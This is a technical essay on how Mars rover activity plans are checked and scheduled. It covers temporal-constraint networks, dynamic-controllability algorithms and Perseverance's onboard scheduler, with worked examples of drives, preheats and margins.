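*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the later tools. The Phoenix lander of 2008 used an interface with APGEN's own scheduler. Curiosity's planning program, MSLICE, includes a Plan Advisor that JPL added in response to feedback from the Spirit and Opportunity teams. Its users can enter constraints between activities, and in 2025 they still occasionally did.

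Perseverance's team plans in COCPIT, a web-based program that grew out of a planning tool from Ames. People at different sites can edit the same plan, and according to the paper *COCPIT*, the program continuously checks that the plan satisfies its constraints. Users set when each activity may start and which other activities it depends on. A dictionary of activities supplies further constraints, such as the equipment each one needs. COCPIT then calls the scheduler Copilot, which returns a plan with fixed start times.

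Unlike MAPGEN, which maintained a flexible network, Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one afterwards during the same run (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). JPL chose this method because the planned onboard scheduler, with its slow processor, would have to work the same way.

For each activity, Copilot first calculates when each constraint would allow it to run and looks for times that satisfy them all. It then checks whether the battery can supply the energy and whether the rover can be awake and warm enough. If no time remains, Copilot leaves the activity out.

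Crosscheck explains such omissions. It first finds where in the priority order the activity stopped fitting. If the activity is fortieth in line, Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with the omitted activity and roughly the first half of the activities ahead of it. If the activity now fits, the conflict arises later in the list; if not, it arises earlier. Repeated halving finds this point in about six runs. Crosscheck then searches for the smallest set of constraints that have no permitted time in common, trying single constraints, then pairs, then groups of three. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but in realistic plans Agrawal and colleagues never needed more than three constraints to explain a conflict.

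In one example from *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), an activity's start window is incompatible with the rule about which relay passes the activity may overlap. Planners cannot move the pass or change the rule, so they have to change the window. In another, a constraint requires two activities that need the same equipment to run in parallel, and the planner would probably remove that constraint.

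An energy shortage seldom has a single cause, so Crosscheck ranks every activity before a chosen time by how much energy it uses. In a sample plan, preheating the wheels uses about 232 watt-hours and preheating the arm about 162, far more than anything else. The ranking can mislead because the 2020 version did not account for when the battery was full. If it was full at some point in the morning, earlier activities cannot have caused an afternoon shortage, but the ranking still included them.

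Agrawal and colleagues contrast Crosscheck with MAPGEN, which they say did not explicitly indicate why it could not achieve a result. Bresina and colleagues instead report that MAPGEN could produce an explanation, but operators could not use it. Crosscheck's explanations are shorter partly because Copilot has already fixed the times of earlier activities, so Crosscheck does not need to trace the constraints behind them. But Copilot does not go back and try other times for those activities. When it omits an activity, a different arrangement might still have fit everything, and the human planner has to find it by changing constraints and running Copilot again.

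Before the landing, JPL evaluated Crosscheck in weekly sessions where its intended users made plans and diagnosed failures. Agrawal and colleagues report positive feedback and say that users could usually tell what to change from the notes alone. Users without a background in scheduling found some of the terms unfamiliar and needed more training. The developers give no success rates or times, and no comparison with users working without Crosscheck.

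Copilot's first role on Mars was also narrower than the 2020 plans suggest. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that in March 2021 Copilot scheduled the rover's heating and sleep periods. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gave it more freedom over time. In February 2025 the mission was using COCPIT, Copilot and Crosscheck together with a simulator built from the flight software. Another tool, AutoRML, copied the plan and changed its times to match the rover's latest report, because the onboard scheduler could have departed widely from the plan the team had seen.

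Connell and colleagues found it harder to win agreement and trust than to write the software. When the onboard scheduler took over, the ground tools at first added constraints to every plan to keep activities in order and limit how far they could shift. The constraints made the scheduler less flexible, but they let operators predict its schedules while they got used to working with it.

### Constraints that nobody entered

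These tests check a plan only against the constraints entered in the tool. Suppose nobody had entered the constraint that photography follows the drive in the drive example. The arrow from *p* to *d* would be missing, and the engineer's request would no longer create a negative cycle. The tool would accept heating at 11:00, a drive from 11:40 to 14:10, and photography from 14:00 to 14:30, so the rover would start taking pictures ten minutes before it arrived.

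Agrawal and colleagues argue that users can usually infer a missing constraint from an activity in an invalid place. That is plausible if the error is visible on the screen, but it may not be at first. If the operator had originally placed the heating at 10:00 and the pictures at 13:30, the drive would end at 13:10 and the plan would look right. If someone later moved the heating to 11:00, a tool like MAPGEN would move the drive but leave the pictures at 13:30, in the middle of the drive. An operator who is used to the tool blocking bad moves may assume this one is safe because the tool allowed it. An ordinary checker without the constraint would also miss the error, but its users would be less accustomed to relying on it during every edit.

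Perseverance's tools reduce this risk by adding many constraints automatically, for example to keep incompatible activities out of communication passes. But according to Hazelrig and colleagues, when the mission was preparing to land, software checked about 60 of its roughly 800 flight rules, and teams checked most of the rest by hand. Even the constraints that users enter may reach the rover in a simplified form. The ground software could combine several time windows by accepting only the times common to all of them, but operators found this too strict and settled for an approximation that should work 99 percent of the time.

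A constraint can also contain the wrong number. In the original example, the tool allows the drive to start as late as 11:30, based on an expected duration of 150 minutes. If the drive started then and loose sand stretched it to 170 minutes, the rover would not finish taking the pictures until 14:50, twenty minutes after the relay pass began.

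## Checking plans whose activity durations are uncertain

An ordinary consistency check treats the duration of a drive as something the planner may choose. If the network lets a drive last between 30 and 60 minutes, the check passes as long as one duration in that range, perhaps 45 minutes, fits the other constraints. On Mars, the duration depends on the terrain, and the executive learns it only when the drive ends. A duration like this, which the environment sets within known bounds, is called contingent. Turns posed the same difficulty for Deep Space 1. In *Robust Periodic Planning and Execution for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Pell, Gat and colleagues explain that the planner could estimate how long a turn would take, but the executive could only observe its end.

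Planning for the longest drive does not always work, because it assumes that finishing early does no harm. Nilsson, Doherty and Kvarnström point this out in *Incremental Dynamic Controllability in Cubic Worst-Case Time*, using the example of a dinner that is ready too early and goes cold before anyone wants to eat. Suppose a rover must take pictures between 5 and 15 minutes after a drive. If the team assumes a 60-minute drive and fixes the pictures at minute 65, but the drive ends at minute 30, the rover takes the pictures 35 minutes after the drive, which is too late.

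### Weak, strong and dynamic controllability

A simple temporal network with uncertainty contains ordinary constraints, which the executive must satisfy, and contingent links, whose lengths it cannot choose. Each contingent link has a positive lower bound and a finite upper bound. Fixing every contingent duration at one of its possible values produces an ordinary simple temporal network, called a projection. The drive has one projection for each length from 30 to 60 minutes.

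Bit-Monnot and Morris (2023), in *Dynamic Controllability of Temporal Plans in Uncertain and Partially Observable Environments*, define three properties of such a network. It is weakly controllable if every projection is consistent. Weak controllability is of little practical use, because the executive might need to know the drive's duration before the drive begins. The network is strongly controllable if a single schedule works in every projection, so the executive doesn't need to observe anything. It is dynamically controllable if the executive has a strategy that always works and relies only on what it has observed so far.

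The formal definition of a dynamic strategy rules out foresight by comparing projections. If the strategy starts an activity at time *t* in one projection, it must also start that activity at time *t* in any other projection where exactly the same contingent durations have ended by then, with the same lengths. Bit-Monnot and Morris let the executive react at the moment it observes an event, whereas some other researchers require a short delay.

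The table applies these definitions to a drive that starts at minute 0. The preheat warms the camera and always takes 20 minutes.

| Requirement | Start times that suit a 30-minute drive | Start times that suit a 60-minute drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures start 5 to 15 minutes after the drive ends | 35 to 45 | 65 to 75 | Dynamically but not strongly controllable |
| Preheat finishes 0 to 10 minutes after the drive ends | 10 to 20 | 40 to 50 | Only weakly controllable |
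| Preheat finishes 0 to 25 minutes after the drive ends | 10 to 35 | 40 to 65 | Dynamically but not strongly controllable |
| Camera is ready by the end of the drive, after at most 30 minutes of being kept warm | 10 or earlier | 10 to 40 | Strongly controllable |

No fixed start time for the pictures works for both a short and a long drive, but the executive can start taking them five minutes after the wheels stop.

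The preheat with the 10-minute limit cannot work this way. If the executive waits until the drive has ended, the camera is ready 20 minutes later, which is too late. To allow for a 30-minute drive, it must start the preheat by minute 20. The rover is still driving at that point whether the drive will take 30 minutes or 60, so the executive has no information to distinguish the two cases. If it starts the preheat then and the drive takes 60 minutes, the camera is ready 20 minutes early. A suitable preheat time exists for every possible drive duration, but the executive cannot choose it in time.

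Engineers can remove the problem by changing the requirement. If the camera may be ready up to 30 minutes before the drive ends and stay warm until then, starting the preheat at minute 10 always works. The camera is ready at minute 30, which is when the shortest drive ends and 30 minutes before the longest one does.

### How a wait follows from the constraints

Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001), in *Dynamic Control of Plans with Temporal Uncertainty*, showed that a program can check dynamic controllability efficiently, which they had not expected. Their method works in rounds:

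1. Run the ordinary consistency check and calculate the tightest limits that the constraints imply between each pair of time points.
2. Reject the plan if those limits rule out any possible length of a contingent duration. For example, a rule that the drive must end within 50 minutes is consistent, but the drive may take 60.
3. Add the limits that follow from the executive's inability to foresee when a contingent duration will end.
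4. Repeat until nothing changes or the plan fails one of the first two steps.

The limits added in step 3 depend on whether an activity comes before or after the end of the drive. The pictures always come after it, so they need no new limit. The preheat with the 10-minute limit must start before the drive ends, so its start time has to work for every possible drive duration. It must start at most 20 minutes before the end, which means no earlier than minute 40 if the drive takes 60 minutes. It must also start at least 10 minutes before the end, which means no later than minute 20 if the drive takes 30 minutes. No start time meets both limits, so the method rejects the plan.

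If the preheat may finish up to 25 minutes after the drive, it can start before or after the drive ends, but still no more than 20 minutes before. The drive could last until minute 60, so while the rover is driving, the executive can't safely start the preheat before minute 40. Once the drive has ended, the preheat can't start too early. The executive must therefore wait until minute 40 or until the drive ends, whichever comes first. In general, if a contingent activity lasts at most *y* and another activity may start at most *v* before it ends, the wait lasts *y* − *v*, unless the contingent activity ends first.

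Starting the preheat as soon as this wait is over always works. If the drive ends at minute 33, the preheat starts then and the camera is ready 20 minutes later, at minute 53. If the drive takes the full hour, the preheat starts at minute 40 and finishes just as the rover stops. A wait can also affect other activities. If a power supply must come on exactly five minutes before the preheat, the executive must not switch it on before minute 35 unless the drive has ended. The executive also needs further checks to ensure that the two activities stay five minutes apart.

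### From waits to forbidden cycles

According to its developers' analysis, the 2001 method's running time could grow with the size of the numbers in the plan as well as with the number of time points. The same plan might therefore take longer to check if its durations were written in seconds rather than minutes. Morris and Muscettola (2005) removed the dependence on the size of the numbers in *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* by adding labels to the arrows of the distance graph used in the ordinary check.

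Let *d* be the start of the drive, *e* its end and *c* the start of the camera preheat. With the 10-minute limit, the preheat must start between 20 and 10 minutes before *e*, which gives the following graph.

| Meaning | Arrow |
|---|---|
| The drive may take as little as 30 minutes | *d* → *e*, weight 30, lower-case label |
| The drive may take as long as 60 minutes | *e* → *d*, weight −60, upper-case label |
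| The preheat starts at least 10 minutes before the drive ends | *e* → *c*, weight −10 |
| The preheat starts at most 20 minutes before the drive ends | *c* → *e*, weight 20 |

In an ordinary network, the arrows for the drive would have weights 60 and −30, because the planner could choose any length between those limits. The labelled arrows instead represent the extreme cases that the executive must handle, with lower-case arrows for the shortest durations and upper-case arrows for the longest.

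Rules then combine neighbouring arrows and add their weights. The arrow from *c* to *e* and the upper-case arrow from *e* to *d* combine into an arrow from *c* to *d* with weight 20 − 60 = −40. The new arrow keeps the upper-case label and represents a wait, which means that while the drive continues, the preheat must not start before minute 40. If the wait ends before the drive can end, another rule removes the label, because the executive must then always wait the full time. The camera that can stay warm has a wait of 60 − 50 = 10 minutes, and no drive ends before minute 30, so its preheat can never start before minute 10.

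A lower-case arrow combines with the arrow after it only if the second arrow's weight is negative. Here the arrows from *d* to *e* and from *e* to *c* give an arrow from *d* to *c* with weight 30 − 10 = 20, so the preheat must start by minute 20. This arrow and the wait form a cycle whose weights total 20 − 40 = −20.

Such a cycle, called a semi-reducible negative cycle, proves that the network is not dynamically controllable. Its total is negative, and the rules can replace every lower-case arrow on it. The total in this example uses the drive's shortest duration in one place and its longest in another. No single drive can have both durations, but at minute 20 it is still unknown which one the executive will need to allow for.

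A cycle can have a negative total without being forbidden. For the pictures, the corresponding cycle has weights 30, 15, −5 and −60, which also add up to −20, so no fixed start time works. The latest one for the shortest drive is minute 45, and the earliest for the longest drive is minute 65. But the lower-case arrow leads to *e*, and the next arrow has a weight of 15 because the pictures may start after the drive ends. The rules therefore cannot replace the lower-case arrow, and the cycle is not forbidden. The executive will have the actual length of the drive before it has to act.

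### Morris's cubic-time algorithm

Applying the rules everywhere would produce many arrows that don't affect the answer. The algorithm in *Dynamic Controllability and Dispatchability Relationships* (Morris, 2014) instead works backwards from the time points where negative arrows end. As Hunsberger and Posenato (2023) explain in *A faster algorithm for converting simple temporal networks with uncertainty*, it follows other arrows backwards from each negative one and adds up the weights until the total is no longer negative. It then adds an arrow that bypasses the negative one. If the search reaches another time point where a negative arrow ends, the algorithm deals with that point before it continues.

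For the preheat with the 10-minute limit, it proceeds like this:

1. Negative arrows end at *d* and *c*. The algorithm starts with *d* and goes back along the upper-case arrow to *e*, for a total of −60.
2. It continues back to *c* along the arrow with weight 20, for a total of −40. A negative arrow also ends at *c*, so the algorithm pauses its work on *d*.
3. From *c*, it goes back to *e* for a total of −10, and then along the lower-case arrow to *d* for a total of 20. This is not negative, so it adds an arrow from *d* to *c* with weight 20 and finishes its work on *c*.
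4. It resumes its work on *d* with the total of −40 at *c*. The new arrow takes it back to *d* with a total of −20.

The algorithm is now back at *d*, which it has not finished, and the total is still negative. It has found the forbidden cycle, so it rejects the plan. If it can finish every such point without returning to an unfinished one with a negative total, the network is dynamically controllable.

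With *n* time points, there are at most *n* searches, and each takes time proportional to at most *n*², so the total is at most proportional to *n*³. *Classical Dynamic Controllability* (2014) gives a bound of *n*⁵ for the 2005 method and *n*⁴ for a version that Morris published in 2006. If constant factors are ignored, a plan with 100 time points needs ten billion steps at *n*⁵ and one million at *n*³. According to the same paper, a small change that makes the original 2001 method stop earlier lowers its bound to *n*⁴, which is better than the bound of its 2005 replacement. The paper also describes the 2001 method's rules as more intuitive.

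### Later algorithms and harder plans

A rover's plan may have many time points but only a few contingent durations, so *Faster Dynamic Controllability Checking for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (Cairo, Hunsberger and Rizzi, 2018) searches once for each contingent duration instead of once for each time point. With *n* time points, *m* constraints and *k* contingent durations, its algorithm takes time proportional to *mn* + *k*²*n* + *kn* log *n*. *Speeding Up the RUL− Dynamic-Controllability-Checking Algorithm for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2022) makes this algorithm about ten times faster in practice, mainly by adding far fewer arrows. Hunsberger and Posenato do not expect anyone to improve on the 2018 algorithm's worst-case bound.

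A planner that adds activities one at a time would have to repeat the whole check after each addition. Nilsson and colleagues' incremental algorithm avoids this by reusing earlier results, and its worst-case time is cubic. The algorithm would suit an editor like MAPGEN.

Passing the check proves that a strategy exists, but the executive must still carry one out. A complete list of what to do in every case could be exponentially long. Researchers therefore convert the network into a dispatchable form, in which the executive keeps a window of permitted times for each time point. When an event occurs, the executive updates only the windows of directly connected points. The algorithm that Hunsberger and Posenato published in 2023 does this conversion faster than Morris's for networks with few constraints and few contingent durations.

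The check becomes much harder if the planner leaves choices open, such as whether the arm moves before or after the drive. *Complexity Bounds for the Controllability of Temporal Networks* (2019) proves that checking dynamic controllability is then PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm handles every such network in polynomial time. A planner can avoid this by choosing the order before the check, but a plan that fails in one order may pass in the other. Another approach treats the environment as the executive's opponent in a timed game and uses a model checker to look for a winning strategy.

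These algorithms assume that the executive notices immediately when the drive ends. If the signal arrives up to 10 minutes late and the executive cannot tell how late it is, it can still start the pictures five minutes after the signal, because they will then start between 5 and 15 minutes after the drive. If the delay could reach 12 minutes, no waiting time would be safe for every drive. Bit-Monnot and Morris give a similar example from spaceflight, in which a temperature rise starts a process on the spacecraft but the sensor reports the rise after an uncertain delay. They present what they believe to be the first polynomial-time algorithm that always gives the correct answer when the executive cannot observe some events. An earlier algorithm (2007) could accept a plan that was not controllable, which is a more dangerous error for a plan checker than rejecting a controllable one.

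Recent work also applies the check outside spaceflight. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) calculates how much extra time factory jobs need to meet their deadlines in the worst case. It starts with each job's shortest possible time and adds the same allowance to every job, equal to the largest overrun any job could have. A smaller allowance would leave at least one job at risk of missing its deadline. The guarantee is simple to state, but it gives jobs with predictable tasks more extra time than they need, because every job gets as much as the least predictable one.

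### When the bounds are not certain

The controllability check gives a 31-minute drive as much weight as a 45-minute one, even if the 31-minute drive almost never happens, and leaves out a 61-minute drive entirely. A probabilistic simple temporal network instead gives each contingent duration a probability distribution, so a check can assess how likely the executive is to meet every constraint. Bit-Monnot and Morris note that researchers have adapted both strong and dynamic controllability to such networks.

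Suppose the drive times are normally distributed with a mean of 45 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. If the executive starts the preheat with the 10-minute limit at minute 30, the camera is ready at minute 50. The plan succeeds if the drive ends between minutes 40 and 50, which happens about 68% of the time. If drive times were instead spread evenly between 30 and 60 minutes, no strategy could succeed more than a third of the time. The ordinary check rejects the plan in both cases. A team might accept a 68% chance for an optional picture but not for an activity that could damage the camera.

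The check can also be too optimistic. It accepts the plan for the camera that can stay warm, with a preheat at minute 10, because the plan works for every drive of 30 to 60 minutes. With a standard deviation of 5 minutes, about 99.7% of drives fall within those bounds. If the ground is more variable and the standard deviation is 10 minutes, only about 87% do, so the plan fails on more than one drive in eight.

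Engineers can combine the two approaches by choosing bounds that a duration is unlikely to exceed and then running the ordinary check. If each of five contingent durations has at most a 1% chance of falling outside its bounds, a plan that passes has at least a 95% chance of success. Narrower bounds make the check easier to pass but weaken the guarantee. If the drive is assumed to take between 40 and 50 minutes, the preheat with the 10-minute limit passes when it starts at minute 30. However, under the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, those bounds cover only the same 68% of drives.

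Checks can also go wrong when activity durations are related. The standard definition assumes that contingent durations vary independently, so the check allows for every combination of values. Two drives over the same sand will probably both be slow or both be fast, so the check may reject a good plan because of a combination that would hardly ever occur. Wrongly assuming independence also makes probability calculations inaccurate. If each drive has a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 81% if they are independent, but 90% if they are always late together.

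A fault can also end a drive well before its usual length, as happened on many of Perseverance's drives on the climb out of Jezero Crater. The executive can enforce an upper bound by stopping the rover after 60 minutes, although the rover may then be short of its target. It cannot enforce a lower bound in the same way. If a fault ends the drive at minute 12, a preheat that started at minute 10 will finish 18 minutes after the rover has stopped. This may only waste some energy, but the check covers only drives within the bounds, so the plan needs a separate response to such a fault.

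### Use on spacecraft

No flown mission is known to have run a dynamic-controllability check before committing a plan, though mission teams do not publish everything about their software, so one of them may have run the check without reporting it. Published evidence shows that spacecraft have executed flexible plans, but a flexible plan can be executed without this check. For example, an executive can start the preheat with the 10-minute limit at any time an ordinary network allows, and only later may it become clear that the drive is taking too long.

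The designers of the Remote Agent knew about this problem. *Issues in Temporal Reasoning for Autonomous Control Systems* (1998) describes the plans for Deep Space 1 as simple temporal networks and distinguishes between events that the executive controls and those it does not. The paper's other main topic is how quickly the executive can update the network during execution. The designers proposed adding implied links to speed up these updates, and expected them to help with uncontrollable events too. But the Remote Agent flew two years before Morris, Muscettola and Vidal published their method.

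Hunsberger and Posenato's 2023 paper redraws part of a plan from the Remote Agent researchers' work as a network with uncertainty. The engine's warm-up takes between 1 and 60 time units, and each turn takes between 1 and 30. The executive controls when these activities start but not how long they last. It does control how long the engine thrusts and how long the spacecraft keeps pointing in the required direction. The example shows that the theory suits real spacecraft activities, but it is not evidence that the Remote Agent ran the check.

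Researchers have continued to develop these methods for spacecraft. *Flexible Execution of Temporal Plans with Uncertainty for Autonomous Spacecraft*, a 2020 Chinese study, proposes a way for a deep-space probe to execute such plans while out of contact with the ground, but it describes research rather than use on a mission.

Perseverance's onboard scheduler relies on margins and reschedules activities as conditions change. Rescheduling helps when new information arrives in time to use it, as it does for the pictures after the drive. It would not help the preheat with the 10-minute limit, because the executive would have to start the preheat by minute 20, at least ten minutes before the drive's duration could be known.

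## Margins in activity models and the scheduler aboard Perseverance

For more than two years after it landed, Perseverance started its activities at times that people had fixed on Earth. This practice ended on 5 October 2023, when a scheduler called On Board Planner took over (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). On Board Planner is the onboard part of Simple Planner, which also includes the ground software. The team needs margins against prediction errors with either method, and the methods differ mainly in where the team puts those margins.

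### The cost of fixed start times

In the older practice, called master and submaster sequencing, a master sequence starts each submaster at a set time. If one submaster overruns, the rover may have to cancel the next one and later activities that depend on it. Planners therefore assume a slow drive, cold motors and high energy use.

Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) report in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that planners chose durations long enough to keep such cancellations to fewer than one plan in 100. When an activity is cancelled, the team not only loses it but also has to find out where the plan failed and decide how to continue from there.

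On most sols, however, the rover finishes early and waits. The 2022 paper cites the 2016 study of Curiosity's productivity, which found that submasters in several science campaigns finished more than 20% early on average. This figure compares the time planned for a submaster with the time it took, and the 2022 paper treats submasters as a reasonable proxy for activities. The figure is not the share of a sol that the rover wasted, because a sol also includes sleep. Planners could not have recovered the time by cutting every estimate by a fifth, because durations vary, and an estimate that is longer than needed on firm ground may be barely long enough on sand.

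A rover usually keeps its computer on while it waits for the next activity's start time. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, notes that Perseverance loses charge just by being awake, so idle time also uses energy. This loss matters more each year as the output of the rover's nuclear power source declines.

Cautious predictions can also keep work out of a plan. Gaines gives an example from Curiosity's sol 1170, when planners could not get the predicted charge up to the required minimum, so they dropped an activity for the rover's mineralogy instrument and shortened some weather measurements.

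Too much heating can make a measurement worse. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on Perseverance's arm, needs a minimum temperature but works best at a particular one. When start times were fixed, planners assumed cold conditions and allowed a long preheat, so the instrument was often warmer than ideal when it took measurements.

### How On Board Planner builds a schedule

Operators still choose what the rover does. They send a plan file that gives each activity a window of permitted times, a priority, and a predicted duration and energy use. The file also lists dependencies. For example, photography might have to wait until a drive has succeeded, and another activity might be allowed only when a certain instrument is working. Some activities are mandatory and others optional. Operators also set a minimum battery charge, the charge that must remain for the next plan, and the communication windows,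 which On Board Planner cannot move.

The scheduler then takes the activities in order of priority. For each one, it does the following:

1. It starts with the permitted times and removes those that would break a dependency, exceed the limit on power, or need more command sequences to run at once than the rover can handle.
2. It calculates the heating that the activity needs. Motors need a longer preheat on a cold morning than in the afternoon, and two activities that use the same motors can share one. To limit the work, the scheduler divides the day into intervals of, for example, 15 minutes and assumes a constant temperature within each.
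3. It checks that the rover can be awake when necessary and that the battery will stay above its minimum. This prediction starts from an onboard estimate of the current charge.
4. If everything fits, it places the activity with its heating and waking periods, and moves on to the next one.

This method is greedy and, like that of the ground scheduler Copilot, never moves an activity it has already placed. Suppose a 30-minute panorama may start at any time between 11:00 and 13:00, and another 30-minute observation with the same camera must start at 11:00. If the panorama has the higher priority, the scheduler will probably place it at 11:00 and leave out the other observation, even though both would fit if the panorama started at 11:30. Operators can avoid this by giving the less flexible observation the higher priority.

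JPL accepted such losses because the scheduler has to share a 133-megahertz processor with about 90 other tasks. The developers worked out a formula for its running time, which Chien reproduces. For large plans, the time grows with the cube of the number of activities. They also showed that every part of the calculation must end. They replaced a numerical search in the heating calculation with a table, so that step always takes the same time. According to Gaines, a scheduling run took six seconds on average in the first year.

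The scheduler often produces a different schedule from the one a person would choose. Hazelrig and colleagues train operators to expect that nine times out of ten an activity will start as early as its window allows, even if a later start would save energy. They warn that operators might otherwise expect the scheduler to minimise heating or time awake.

### Changes between scheduling runs

A separate program, the executive, checks the schedule about once a second and should start or stop activities within a couple of seconds of the scheduled time. The scheduler runs at a lower priority so that a long calculation does not delay more urgent software.

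The scheduler can take tens of seconds to run, and the rover keeps working in the meantime. If the scheduler could move an activity that was about to start, the executive might start it at the old time, in conflict with the new schedule. A commit window prevents this by stopping the scheduler from moving activities due to start soon after a run begins. The developers built a model that predicted the length of each run, and they could have used it to adjust the window to match. They decided that the benefit did not justify the extra software and testing, so the flown version uses a fixed-length window.

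Between runs, the executive can pull a later activity forward if the rover is idle and the activity's conditions are already met. If an activity cannot start on time, the executive pushes it back. If the activity has waited too long, the executive vetoes it and stops trying to start it under the current schedule. The executive also monitors temperatures, so it can start heating later on a warm day and heat for longer on a cold one.

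Larger changes require a new schedule. The scheduler runs again in these cases:

- A new plan takes effect or the rover wakes up.
- An activity fails, or the executive aborts or vetoes it.
- An activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount.
- A timer runs out, which happens hourly while the rover is awake.

The On Board Planner has limited control over the hardware. To carry out an activity, it starts a command sequence, just as a master sequence would. The flight software beneath it checks for conflicts between activities and monitors for faults such as excessive power use. These protections already guarded against human errors in commands.

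### A drive that ends early

Suppose Perseverance wakes at 10:00 for a drive. The team expects 40 minutes of heating, 150 minutes of driving and 30 minutes of photography before a relay pass at 14:30. In a plan with fixed times, the team also adds a 20-minute margin after the drive, so photography starts at 13:30.

With the On Board Planner, the team leaves out this margin and sets start windows instead. The drive may start from 10:15, and photography may start between the end of the drive and 14:00. In this example, the motors warm up in 25 minutes and the drive takes only 120 minutes.

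| Event | Fixed start times | On Board Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Motors are warm | 10:25 | 10:25 |
| Drive starts | 10:40 | 10:25 |
| Drive ends | 12:40 | 12:25 |
| Photography starts | 13:30 | 12:25 |
| Photography ends | 14:00 | 12:55 |

When activities have fixed start times, the rover waits 15 minutes before the drive and 50 minutes after it. The On Board Planner recovers all 65 minutes because the executive starts the drive as soon as the motors are warm and starts photography as soon as the wheels stop.

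The early end of the drive also triggers a scheduling run. The scheduler now has more than an hour and a half between the end of photography and the relay pass. It can add an optional observation if the battery has enough charge, or let the rover sleep.

### A drive that runs late

On another sol, the same drive starts at 10:40, but loose sand slows the rover. It is still moving at 13:10, when photography should start, so the executive delays photography until the drive ends at 13:40. The rover finishes taking pictures at 14:10, twenty minutes before the relay pass. With the fixed times above, the drive would still have been running when photography was due at 13:30, and the rover might have lost the pictures. A larger margin would have protected them, but it would have made the rover wait longer after every normal drive.

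Flexible start times are not enough if the drive continues past 14:00, because photography could not then finish before the relay pass. The executive would veto it, and a new scheduling run could not fit it in. The team might then have no pictures for planning the next drive.

Operators can prevent this with a cutoff, a time when an activity must stop even if it is unfinished. If the rover needs up to ten minutes to end the drive properly, a cutoff at 13:50 leaves enough time to start photography by 14:00. The rover may stop short of its target, but the team gets its pictures. Chien describes the opposite case, in which the photography needs the cutoff because it comes before a drive that has a latest start time.

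### The margins that remain

Moffi and colleagues write that, even with On Board Planner, the ground team still makes somewhat conservative predictions of duration and energy, although it bases them on past performance. Waldram (2025) points out in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that an activity's scheduled duration no longer contains the separate margin used in traditional operations.

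This change is possible because one activity can now use time that another has saved. With fixed start times, three activities with 20-minute margins reserve an hour in total, but none can use another's unused margin. With flexible start times, a single 20-minute margin at the end of the chain covers a 20-minute overrun in any one of the three, but not in all three on the same sol, which could happen if a cold morning slowed them all down.

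The battery has its own margin. According to Waldram, the predicted charge in a plan cannot fall below 40%, which limits how much time the team can give an autonomous drive. The actual charge is usually higher than predicted, so the rover can often drive for longer. Operators can let the drive continue until a set time of day, and its command sequence can end it sooner if the charge falls too low.

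Other margins compensate for weaknesses in On Board Planner. If an activity needs heating and has a narrow start window, a slightly longer preheat can push the start past the end of the window. The rover then drops an activity it had enough time and energy to do. Hazelrig and colleagues call this brittleness. At first, operators had to work around it by hand, which was tedious and required them to understand the flight software in detail.

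The ground planning tool COCPIT now looks for heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility. It adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier, so that the rover is awake and heating in time. Running the computer and heaters for those extra minutes uses energy, and heating may take more because the hardware is colder earlier in the day. This margin resembles the old conservative preheat, but COCPIT applies it only to the activities most likely to need it.

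Some hardware does not suit flexible operation. The heater on the arm that handles rock samples puts extra mechanical load on the arm when it switches on or off. To avoid damage and false alarms from the fault protection, operators have to force the rover to stay awake across several activities. SHERLOC is also difficult because it can be used only within a narrow temperature range. Gaines reports that SHERLOC's data improved because On Board Planner heats it more efficiently, while Waldram writes that the instrument tolerates changes to its heating poorly. Both can be true, because a preheat that matches the actual temperature helps the instrument, but a small error can take it outside its range.

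### Results since October 2023

The On Board Planner soon became the normal way to run the rover. The table counts only activities that scientists or engineers requested, so it leaves out heating and sleep.

| Total up to | Plans | Sols covered | Activities | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 | 13 km |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 | 17.4 km |
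| December 2025 | over 400 | over 700 | over 12,000 | over 20 km |

The first row comes from Waldram and the second from Chien. The last comes from *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), the abstract of a later talk with the same title. The abstract also reports that the rover revised its schedule 16 times a day on average.

These totals show that the mission relied on the scheduler, but not how much it gained. The clearest single benefit came soon after the handover, when the rover failed to collect rock samples on sols 942 and 947. Moffi and colleagues report that the software switched the rover off after each failed attempt instead of leaving it awake. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge, so the team could try again on the next sol instead of spending it recharging.

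According to the same presentation, On Board Planner added nearly 800 metres of driving, and as much as 75 metres on a single drive. The 800 metres is about 6% of the 13 kilometres the rover had driven by January 2025. These gains must be estimates, because nobody can observe how far the rover would have driven on the same sol with fixed start times. Before deployment, the project estimated that the scheduler would shorten the prime mission by about 70 sols.

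Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, from sol 1319 until September 2025, in which 96% of optional activities ran successfully. They added about 7.7% to the activities the team had planned directly. One of them, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

The 96% is good news for the scientists, but it also suggests that the ground predictions are still too conservative. If they were accurate, the rover would more often lack the time or energy for optional work. The team may also have mostly chosen optional activities that were easy to fit in. Hazelrig and colleagues support the first explanation, writing that the ground power model still contains a great deal of idle time and that optional activities tend to run even when the model would predict too little energy for them.

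Flight experience has not shown the scheduler to be unsafe. Between October 2023 and early 2025, engineers filed 159 anomaly reports for the whole mission, 25 of them related to Simple Planner. Waldram counts anything new in operations as related, and many of the problems appeared on the ground. Five reports involved flaws in the onboard software, according to Gaines, and two of these flaws each led to the loss of an activity. In one case, the scheduler failed to place an activity, though the software was only partly to blame. In the other, an unusual way of activating a plan exposed a flaw that made the software reject the file.

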